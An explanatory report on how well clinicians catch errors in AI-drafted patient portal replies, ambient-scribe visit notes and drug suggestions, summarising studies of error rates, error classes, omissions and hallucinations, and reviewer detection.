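# Can busy clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted patient messages, visit notes and drug suggestions?

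## What do language models draft for clinicians, and what is review meant to do?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and answer questions in ordinary language. Since about 2023, hospitals and clinics have used LLMs to draft text that doctors, nurses and pharmacists used to write themselves. An LLM can draft replies to messages that patients send through a patient portal, the clinic's secure website or app. It can be part of an AI scribe, software that turns a recording of a visit into a draft clinical note. It can also suggest a drug when given a patient's details.

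In each case a clinician reads the draft, makes any needed changes and signs off, which sends the message, files the note or places the order. Most of this happens inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the patient's chart. LLMs make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and clinics rely on the clinician who signs to find them. How well clinicians can do this depends partly on what they can check the draft against, which differs a good deal between a message, a note and a prescription.

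### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered about AI in their practice, 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The share using it to draft replies to patients' portal messages roughly doubled, from 9% to 19%. Use for assistive diagnosis, the reported category closest to drug suggestions, rose from 12% to 17%.

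Hospitals have adopted AI scribes faster than individual doctors have. By June 2025, nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used EHR, had adopted them, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). But many clinicians may seldom use the scribe their hospital has bought. Vanderbilt's medical center offered one to more than 2,400 clinicians on January 15, 2025, and by March 31 it was used for 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied five US academic centers between 2023 and 2025. They found that 780 of the 1,357 clinicians who had a scribe and whose use could be measured used it for fewer than half of their notes.

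### A reply to a portal message

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal, and message volume rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025). In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) cite research in which clinicians handled up to 20 messages a day and spent 50 minutes a day in the inbox, 37% of it outside working hours. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) cite a much heavier load for primary care physicians: about 150 inbox messages and 1.5 hours a day. An EHR inbox also collects items such as test results, which may explain part of the difference. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo,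 Hu and colleagues (2026) cite a study of more than 1,700 physicians that linked messages asking for medical advice to significantly more after-hours work, especially for specialists.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital from March to June 2024 and described how replies to patient messages are drafted there. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, first sorts each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, the written instructions for the drafting model. The EHR sends GPT-4 that prompt, the patient's message and an extract from the chart, which includes the patient's name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. GPT-4 then writes a draft. The clinician sees the message and the draft and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software does not let anyone send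 the draft straight to the patient.

The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. They used more than a tenth of the suggested text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. In an earlier pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, clinicians started from an available draft 20% of the time on average (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*).

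What a draft can get right is limited by which parts of the patient's chart the model receives. Stanford's model received the last clinic note and selected chart fields. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) examines a model that received the medication list but no clinic notes. If the answer to a patient's question is in a specialist's letter or a plan from two visits ago, such a model has no access to it, and the reviewer has to notice that information is missing and open the chart.

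An example from the Dutch hospital shows how hard such a gap can be to notice. A patient recovering from norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. In their own reply, the clinician named the test the patient was about to have (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut), advised waiting four weeks and explained what would follow if the value came back high. Nothing in the draft looks wrong on its face, and a reviewer needed to have the planned test in mind to improve on it.

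Still, this task has the best written evidence to check a draft against, because the patient's question is on the screen and the chart is a few clicks away. Clinicians have little time to use it, though. In the Dutch study, replies that kept a fair part of the draft were sent a median of 153 seconds after the message was last opened, including any time spent looking at the chart.

### A note from a recorded visit

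Writing notes takes up more of the working day than answering messages. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, the clinicians who later received scribes spent 7.36 hours in the EHR at baseline for every 8 hours of scheduled patient time, including 2.68 hours on documentation. They did 3.53 hours of EHR work outside scheduled hours or on days without scheduled patients.

Using an ambient scribe takes the clinician only a few steps. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a pilot in which the clinician asks everyone in the room for consent, presses record in the EHR's phone app, holds the visit as usual and stops the recording at the end. The software then produces a full note or parts of one, such as the history, examination and plan, usually in less than a minute. The clinician edits the draft and signs it.

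Several steps happen in that minute, and Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, sets them out:

1. A microphone captures the sound of the visit and the device converts it into digital data.
2. Speech recognition turns the data into a transcript. Many systems also assign each stretch of speech to a speaker: clinician, patient or relative.
3. An LLM turns the transcript into a note, following instructions about the format.

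Each step works only from the output of the step before, so early mistakes carry into later steps. If the software attributes the clinician's question to the patient, the LLM may write it up as a symptom the patient reported. The note can also list a relative's illness as the patient's own. Anything the clinician saw but did not say aloud, such as a limp or a rash, never enters the process.

Clinicians reviewing an AI-drafted visit note often can't check it against a recording of the visit. According to a blog's summary of *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, many US institutions never receive the audio from their AI scribe, and most delete the transcript once the clinician has finalized the note. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) adds that vendors follow no common standard for keeping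 audio or transcripts, and that if the audio is deleted immediately, nobody can check the transcript against it later. Even clinicians who have the recording are unlikely to use it much, since replaying a twenty-minute visit takes twenty minutes. They can check older facts, such as a past diagnosis, against the chart, but it doesn't contain what the patient said during the visit.

The clinician then has to check the draft from memory, which works better for some errors than for others. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, point out that a false statement is on the page, where the clinician can recognize it. To notice an omission, the clinician has to recall the missing information unprompted, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

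*Regulating the drafting fiction*, a 2026 analysis of regulators' and other official documents on AI scribes, found that the documents agree most clearly that clinicians must verify the note and remain responsible for it, though they define verification differently. One document requires the clinician to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". A clinician who reads carefully and remembers the visit well can do much of the checking for truth and accuracy. Completeness is much harder to check, because nothing in the draft shows what was left out.

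### A drug suggestion

In the third task, suggesting drugs, the model receives details of the case and names a drug and perhaps a dose. The clinician then decides whether to enter the order.

Doctors meet such suggestions in more than one place. Some put clinical questions to a dedicated tool. OpenEvidence, which makes one, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, but that figure covers questions of every sort (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). Doctors also face drug decisions when they answer portal messages. Scribes are starting to handle orders too. In *The doctor's AI will see you now* (Nebius, 2026), the chief executive of the scribe maker Abridge says that its product can pick up prescriptions and test orders from the conversation and place them. If that works as he describes, a misheard drug name could end up in an order as well as in a note.

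Checking a draft can require both the patient's chart and medical knowledge. One of the patient messages that Liu and colleagues used to test their models, rephrased from a real one, came from a patient who had had a dry cough for three weeks. The patient had noticed it after an increase in the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asked whether the drug was to blame. The clinic told the patient to stop lisinopril and take 50 mg of losartan daily instead. If an LLM had drafted that answer, the reviewer could use the chart to confirm that the patient takes lisinopril and when the dose went up, and to look for anything that makes losartan unsafe. The reviewer would need medical knowledge to judge whether lisinopril causes coughs and whether losartan is a sensible replacement, because the chart would not settle either question.

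A suggestion can agree with everything in the patient's chart and still be a bad choice. This is a problem for tools that answer clinical questions, because doctors who ask about an unfamiliar problem have the least knowledge to check the answer against, unless they look it up elsewhere.

### Four classes of error

Auditors need to agree on what an error is before they can count errors. Biro and colleagues sorted the errors they found in scribe drafts into four classes, and their definitions also work well for the other tasks. The examples below are theirs, lightly reworded.

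| Class | Definition | Example | What finding it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out key information | The ear examination does not specify left or right | Recalling the visit |
| Addition | The draft contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | The patient mentioned no recent flare-ups, but the note has them taking a drug for flare-ups | Recognizing a statement that nobody made |
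| Wrong output | The draft gives something incorrectly | The note links the contrast agent to the wrong test | Recognizing that a detail is off |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not suit the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that have no bearing on the visit | Judging what matters |

Other researchers divide errors more simply, into omissions and commission errors. A commission error is anything in the draft that is false, altered or invented, which includes wrong outputs and most additions. A hallucination is a commission error with no basis in the source. *Beyond human ears* (2025) gives the example of a note that documents an examination the clinician never performed.

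An error's class is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but the scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus." By the definitions above, this is a wrong output, in the same class as a mislabeled test.

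Error types can also be hard to tell apart. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), one patient's prawn allergy was recorded as "nil known". The researchers counted this as a commission error rather than an omission because the record now held a false statement. Inferences can be similarly hard to classify. A physician told TechTarget for *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* (2026) that a scribe had recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein. A tired reader could easily miss that error because it fits the conversation so well.

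### Errors in the draft, errors caught, errors left

An error in a draft does no harm if the reviewer removes it. The detection rate is the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer notices and corrects. A residual error is one still present after sign-off, in the message the patient reads or the note the next doctor relies on. If clinicians use every draft and their edits add no new mistakes, the three quantities fit together like this:

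share of signed documents with an error = share of drafts with an error × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 notes and 200 contain an error (these numbers are invented for illustration). If reviewers fully correct 120 of those, their detection rate is 60%, and 80 faulty notes (8% of the total) enter the record. Suppose a better model then halves the number of faulty drafts to 100, but reviewers come to trust it and check less, a tendency called automation bias. If their detection rate drops to 20%, they correct 20 drafts and sign 80 faulty ones, the same number as before.

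If a clinician corrects two of the three errors in a note, the note still contains an error, so counting notes gives a different result from counting errors. When a clinician discards a drafted portal message, its errors don't reach the patient, whether or not the clinician noticed them.

The amount of editing also doesn't show how many errors clinicians catch. In the Dutch hospital, replies that kept a fair part of the draft still had a median word change of 18%, but a clinician may make a draft warmer or shorter and still leave a wrong dose in it. Measuring detection requires knowing beforehand which drafts are wrong. Researchers can do this with a planted-error study, in which they put known errors into drafts or advice and count how many reviewers act on them.

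## How often are drafted replies to patients wrong?

Researchers have counted different things in unedited draft replies, so no single error rate covers all the studies. In the most detailed study of real messages, two doctors found some shortcoming in almost three quarters of the drafts. At least one of them marked the information as plainly wrong in about one draft in ten. There are fewer estimates of how many drafts could seriously harm a patient, and most come from simulations.

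### 201 drafts to primary care patients

The detailed study comes from Ohio State University's medical center, which tested Epic's drafting tool from September 2023 to April 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-3.5. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*. Analysts pulled the 400 most recent messages to six primary care clinicians and picked 200 that varied in content, language and complexity. They then rewrote the tool's prompts over several rounds, and the clinicians read a new batch of drafts after each round. The 201 drafts in the study come from the last two rounds for each type of message, so they show the tool after much prompt revision.

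Two primary care doctors read each draft alongside the patient's message and judged it against a standard framework for good medical communication. A draft could meet a standard in one sentence and break it in another, so some drafts appear in both columns below.

| Standard | Drafts that met it | Drafts that broke it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 (43%) | 35 (17%) | Repeats the patient's words but misses the point of the question |
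| Gathering information | 43 (21%) | 60 (30%) | Asks about a problem that is not the main one |
| Delivering information | 43 (21%) | 89 (44%) | Answers a question about donating a kidney with facts about donating blood |
| Facilitating next steps | 73 (36%) | 39 (19%) | Agrees to a blood test when the doctor would first need more history |
| Responding to emotion | 9 (4%) | 17 (8%) | Ignores the patient's long-standing distress about a condition |

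Overall, 53 drafts (26%) had only strengths, 55 (27%) had only shortcomings and 93 (46%) had both.

Many of these shortcomings are not factual errors. Of the 89 drafts that delivered information badly, 58 did not address what the patient wanted to know, 32 got the clinic's procedures wrong, and 21 (the one in ten mentioned earlier) contained incorrect information. Some drafts had more than one of these problems.

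That figure could be too high or too low. The researchers counted a problem if either doctor marked it, which raises the number. But the doctors did not see the patients' charts and assumed that anything the model had taken from them was accurate, so they could have missed a draft that ignored a diagnosis. The researchers also chose the messages for variety, so the mix differs from that of an ordinary inbox.

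The doctors would have used, at least in part, 57% of the drafted replies to general messages and 45% of those to clerical ones, such as requests for paperwork or test results. They expected to make major edits to between a third and a half of the drafts they would use. They agreed only modestly about which replies to general messages were worth using. Two of the six clinicians in the trial dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool.

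### Live clinics and simulations

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, covers 23 US studies. Seven took place in live record systems, all using Epic with GPT-4. In the other 16, researchers gave a model old or invented messages outside the clinic. These simulations make it easier to compare models, but they often use tidy, self-contained questions, while real patients often continue a conversation that began weeks earlier.

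The live studies mostly measured whether clinicians used the drafts. In three pilots, including Stanford's, average use was between 12% and 20%, which is a poor guide to accuracy because a busy clinician can skip a correct draft or use a faulty one. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), sixteen primary care physicians rated GPT-4's drafts about as highly as colleagues' replies for information, and higher for style and empathy. The drafts were also longer and harder to read. But the researchers had left out messages that the model could not answer without outside information, which are the ones where a draft is most likely to fail.

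Hong and colleagues, whose live study is also in the review, had one clinician assess GPT-4 drafts. The drafts were clear and fluent, and most were usable with minor edits, but completeness was weaker and accuracy varied with the type of message. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report a much higher error rate in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. A physician found errors in 57 of 100 real drafts, but the researchers had chosen half of the 100 because an automated checker had flagged them.

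Opinions of the same tool can differ sharply between staff roles. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, report on nine University of Colorado clinics where GPT-4 wrote 21,323 drafts and staff used 2,596. In a later survey, 8 of 12 nurses agreed that the drafts carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with only 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians and 2 of 14 medical assistants. Nurses were also the only group that would, on balance, recommend the tool to others. The researchers suggest that physicians may receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model. If so, the nurses and physicians may both have been right about the drafts they saw, but the survey included too few nurses to tell.

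The simulations in the review range more widely:

| Field | Model | Questions | Drafts judged good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgery, simple administrative questions | GPT-4 | 20 | 100% appropriate and complete |
| Vascular surgery, complex medical questions | GPT-4 | 20 | 75% appropriate and complete |
| Ophthalmology, nine subspecialties | GPT-4 | About 20 in each | 54% to 90% appropriate, depending on the subspecialty |
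| Urology | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 47% acceptable |

The rows can't be used to rank the specialties because "acceptable" and "appropriate and complete" are different standards. Harder questions produced worse drafts in both vascular surgery and urology.

AI drafts tend to do better than doctors' replies on tone and about as well on accuracy. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* by Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), 49 clinicians rated GPT-3.5's replies 4.05 out of 5 for accuracy on average and doctors' replies 3.95, a difference that chance could explain. For empathy, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.57 and doctors 3.07. The study had only ten replies of each kind, to different patients, so easier messages could account for some of the gap. But in a dermatology simulation in the review, doctors' replies did better than GPT-3.5's on both accuracy and empathy. In another, GPT-3.5's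 replies to upset patients were about three times as long as the clinicians' and risked inflaming the exchange.

### Newer models and fuller charts

Many of these drafts came from models that had little or no access to the patient's chart. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4 system at the Mayo Clinic that could draw on notes, test results and treatment plans. Clinicians compared the system's replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients with the care team's replies, without knowing the source of each. They rated the care team slightly higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the system slightly higher on empathy. This suggests that access to the chart was not enough for GPT-4 to match the team on content.

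Some of the same researchers later tested newer models at the Mayo Clinic. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, October 2026) compares three replies to each of 51 patient messages from early 2026. One reply was Epic's own draft, from a model that the researchers do not name. The other two came from systems that the hospital runs itself, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash finds relevant information in the hospital's records and a radiation oncology database, and then GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the reply. Six clinicians with access to the patients' charts rated the replies without knowing which system had written each one.

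Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 for overall quality on a five-point scale, compared with 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The raters thought about 70% of the hospital systems' replies needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. Some raters commented that Epic's drafts acknowledged and reassured the patient without answering the question.

The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness, on which the raters also agreed least. The large lead in overall quality is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a reply can score much higher by being fuller and warmer while its facts improve only a little.

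The raters' comments point out some clear mistakes in the replies. All three systems recommended a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test every six months for a prostate cancer patient who needed something else. One Gemini reply included medication information that was not in the chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test. The researchers did not count errors systematically, so these cases show that the better-rated systems make mistakes but not how often.

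The two hospital systems differed from Epic's in their models, prompts and access to records, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The researchers left out routine administrative requests and messages that depended on earlier conversations or attachments the models had no access to. The newest models named in these comparisons date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes of medical knowledge, but they can still use only the parts of the chart that a clinic supplies.

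### How drafts go wrong

Missing context can make a medically sensible reply wrong for the patient. One patient in the Colorado study reported a thin yellowish liquid trickling from one nostril. The draft mentioned a possible leak of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, and urged an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues judged that this reply might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not clinically relevant at the clinic that received the message. The model had no information about the type of clinic.

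Chart information helps only while it is current. In the same study, a patient reported that her hot flashes had subsided, and the draft encouraged her to continue the plant-based diet suggested in her last visit note. The chart was useful here, but if her doctor had later changed the plan by phone and nobody had updated the note, the same process would have produced confident advice to follow the old plan. Drafts can also lack older results. For clerical messages, Ohio State's model received test results from only the previous four months or so, which may be too short a period to show a slow trend.

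Drafts also tend to give advice without first asking the patient questions they should ask. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models with a plain prompt did so in 2%. At the Mayo Clinic, the GPT-4 system gave one patient with an itchy rash generic advice about relieving the itch. A clinician who graded the reply objected that the system had not evaluated the type of rash or checked for worrying symptoms.

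Without those questions, a model can easily misjudge how urgent a problem is. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (2026) tested 24 invented cases with warning signs of serious illness, each under three prompts. In 19 of the 72 responses (26%), the model rated the case as less urgent than was safe. Failing to recognize the urgency or giving reassurance that would delay care was more common than recommending a clearly inappropriate treatment.

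Such misses may be more common in less obvious cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), the chatbot never underestimated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, in 128 responses, but it did underestimate a worsening asthma attack. In its explanations, it listed slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Neither of these tests used drafted replies to portal messages, but replying to a patient can require the same judgment about urgency.

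### A fluent draft with a dangerous gap

Little of this may be visible, as an invented example shows. A 71-year-old woman writes to her primary care clinic: "Urgent care gave me Bactrim for a bladder infection on Saturday. It's helping, but it upsets my stomach. Can I take it with food, or will that stop it working?"

The model drafts this reply: "I'm sorry the antibiotic is upsetting your stomach, and I'm glad the infection is improving. Yes, you can take Bactrim with food, and it will still work. Drink plenty of water and finish the full course, even once you feel better. Please let us know if you develop a fever, back pain or a rash."

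The draft's advice to "finish the full course" of Bactrim is dangerous for this patient because she takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Bactrim can greatly strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding within days. The draft does answer her question and sound kind, and its advice would be good for most patients. A safe response would be to contact her the same day, ask about bleeding or bruising, arrange a clotting test and consider a different antibiotic.

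Her message does not mention warfarin. A model given the same information as Ohio State's model for general messages would not have had that detail either, because the information included age, allergies and future appointments but no medication list. The reviewer has to remember the warfarin or open the list, and nothing in the draft gives them a reason to do either. Doctors who graded this draft without the chart, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, would probably have counted it as a success.

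Suppose the draft had instead thanked her for her message and told her to book an appointment to discuss her medications. That would be an unhelpful reply to a simple question, and most reviewers would quickly see this and rewrite it. But it would also be much safer than the first draft, because the warfarin might come up at the appointment.

### How many drafts could cause harm?

Most of the failures at Ohio State seem unhelpful rather than dangerous. A patient who asks about donating a kidney and gets a reply about donating blood will be annoyed and write again. Quality scores and editing rates don't distinguish such drafts from harmful ones, so researchers have to assess harm separately.

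In a 2024 study by Shan Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, mostly because they misjudged or failed to convey the urgency of the situation. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites similar rates for chatbots that answered real patients' questions directly, with physicians judging 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe.

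By contrast, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) reports that clinicians in the studies it covers generally found no major harmful errors, only occasional inaccuracies. Part of the difference may be that more can go wrong for patients in cancer treatment than for people with general medical questions. The 7% comes from invented messages and an old model, so it is a weak basis for predicting harm in a clinic today. But if even 1% of drafts were dangerous, clinicians would have 200 to catch in every 20,000, which is roughly the number of drafts generated in the Colorado pilot.

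## How often are AI-written visit notes wrong?

Auditors have found at least one error in 25% to 70% of AI-drafted visit notes, depending on which products they tested and what they counted as an error. In one audit of drafts from real patients' visits, physicians judged that about one draft in twenty contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. These figures are for drafts that clinicians had not yet edited or signed.

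Most of the audits use acted visits, because auditors can check the note against a complete script or recording, and many clinics don't keep recordings of real visits. But acted visits tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones.

### Acted visits

Biro and colleagues made scripts by editing transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits, in fields from cardiology to pediatrics. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident (a doctor in training) read the physician's, while one of two commercial AI scribes recorded them. They repeated this with different residents until they had 22 draft notes from each product. The residents then searched the drafts for errors, and two researchers sorted the errors into the four classes described earlier.

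The researchers found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 88 of the 127. They accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product also put a lot of irrelevant or misplaced text into its notes. The researchers did not rate how much harm each error could do, so an ear examination that fails to specify left or right counts as much as a wrong drug.

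Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, did rate harm. They played recordings of 14 acted visits to four commercial AI scribes and a free one. Two clinical experts had listed the key facts each note should contain, and graders checked every draft against that list. This makes omissions much easier to find because graders don't have to remember what the note should include.

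On average, the AI-drafted notes omitted or misstated 26% of the key facts, ranging from 17% for the best product to 46% for the free one. About three quarters of the errors were omissions. Two clinicians judged that the average draft contained three errors that could cause moderate to severe harm, with a range of 0 to 21.

Medication errors were the most common kind, and all five products made them. Two left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The clinicians rated only one error as potentially fatal. In that case, a physician had planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a named antibiotic, but in the free product's note the plan was to consider admission and give antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

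Anderson and colleagues also checked the transcripts from the four commercial products, which averaged 14 errors per visit. Only about a fifth of those errors reached the note. The notes averaged 16 errors each, so most note errors probably arose when the LLM wrote the note rather than during transcription. Better microphones and speech recognition would therefore prevent only some of the errors in notes.

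### 356 drafts from real visits

The audit of real visits comes from the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and used it for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports the physicians' assessments of 356 drafts from their own visits. They checked each draft for four kinds of problem and rated any they found from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

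| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts where the physician rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion (something from the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

About a third of the drafts had at least one problem, some had more than one, and 19 (5.3%) had one that the physician rated 4 or 5. One of these 19 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said the patient had diabetes, and another omitted a CT scan that the physician had discussed. If the 356 drafts were typical, the scribe produced around 400 drafts with errors this serious in two months.

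The true number could well be higher, because the physicians who counted the errors were also the reviewers who were supposed to catch them, so any error they missed went uncounted. They usually assessed a draft on the day of the visit, but the median delay was almost four hours, and they relied on their own knowledge of the visit rather than checking the draft against a transcript. Omissions are the errors they are most likely to have missed.

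Some features of the survey could instead have raised the figures. It asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, so some of the omissions may be matters of taste. Physicians who know they are grading a draft may also read it more carefully than they usually would. Taylor's figures cover only the errors that physicians noticed, so we can't tell from them what share of all the errors that was.

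Taylor also obtained editing figures from the scribe's vendor for 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, and another changed 69.3%. An unedited note may have needed no correction, since the physicians found no problem in about two thirds of the drafts they assessed. They seem to have edited many notes that they would not have called wrong, so much of the editing was probably about style.

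Doctors elsewhere give similar estimates. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 UK general practitioners (GPs) who use scribes, and 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. The GPs could report only the errors they had noticed, a weakness these estimates share with Taylor's.

### 565 notes from three newer scribes

The most recent of these audits, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used LLMs to search for errors. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. None involved a real patient: 57 were UK clinicians' consultations with actors, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 were written by the researchers. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

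The researchers counted errors in three steps:

1. An LLM went through every note twelve times, usually looking for one particular kind of mistake, and proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated how important each one was, and the researchers dropped the least important. This left 5,898.
3. Two LLMs from different companies read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each remaining error. If they disagreed, a third model decided.

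Only 618 findings remained, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no patient record to draw on, and some findings were names, sexes or dates that they had invented. A scribe connected to a clinic's EHR would often have that information. Excluding those findings lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%.

The remaining errors seem to be real. A physician on the research team checked 21 findings and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The bigger uncertainty is how many errors the count leaves out, since the reviewing model flagged nearly every note in a sample when given a more lenient instruction. One scribe also lowers the average, because it supplied half of the notes and had the lowest rate (21%, compared with 40% and 42% for the others). It received written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not make speech recognition errors.

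The researchers work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so finding a high error rate helps their business. They published their prompts and the transcript evidence for every finding, which lets others check the count.

### What the newer scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings. The table shows the groups most likely to affect care, along with the invented names and dates. Several searches could turn up the same mistake, so the number of consultations is a better measure of how widespread a problem was than the number of findings.

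| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Scribes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergy and medication information | 111 | 33 | 3 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | 3 |
| Diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 22 | 1 |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | 2 |
| Examination invented for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | 2 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 3 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | 2 |

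**Allergies and medication.** Some notes left out the patient's allergy status, even though the clinician had asked about it and was prescribing a drug. Others contained the wrong drug or dose. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, for a patient who took ibuprofen for period pain. Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, was recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine. In another consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed half that dose.

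In the most worrying example, a clinician asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which doctors give urgently when they suspect a heart attack. Scribes invented patients' names in much the same way, and one patient was named "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug. Linking the scribe to the EHR would probably fix the name, but it would not recover an inaudible answer about something not yet in the chart.

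All 53 findings of missing diagnoses came from one AI scribe, and they appeared in both of its note formats. In one case, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so a later doctor would have to guess the reason for the advice. This looks like a flaw in the product's design, so a clinic that bought it could have the same gap in many of its notes.

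AI-written notes can record examinations that never happened. During one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section, which presented the patient's description of a rash as if the clinician had seen it. A later doctor would reasonably give a clinician's observation more weight than a patient's description over the phone.

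Almost all the GPs interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* said their scribe did not summarize physical examinations correctly and that they had to type that part themselves. They also tended to get worse summaries of phone calls.

AI-written notes can record plans as already carried out. One clinician planned to arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with reception, but the note recorded the ECG as performed in the clinic that day. If the clinician signs that note, a colleague who reads it has no reason to check that anyone booked the test. Another note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

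These mistakes are easy to overlook because most of the words are right. The clinician did talk about an ECG and both antibiotics, so a reviewer who skims the note will see nothing unfamiliar. The reviewer has to check whether each sentence about them is correct.

### Mistakes by an interpreter

An AI scribe can also accurately record something that was already wrong. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested this with five scripted visits between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver. Three medical students played the clinician, patient and interpreter, and the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. The researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes in August 2025.

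One scribe carried 11 of the 20 translation mistakes into its notes (55%) and the other carried 12 (60%). Across the two scribes, 18 of 20 mistakes in translating the patient's words reached the notes, compared with 5 of 20 in translating the clinician's. The test was small, and a few cases depended on how the researchers defined a mistake that carried over.

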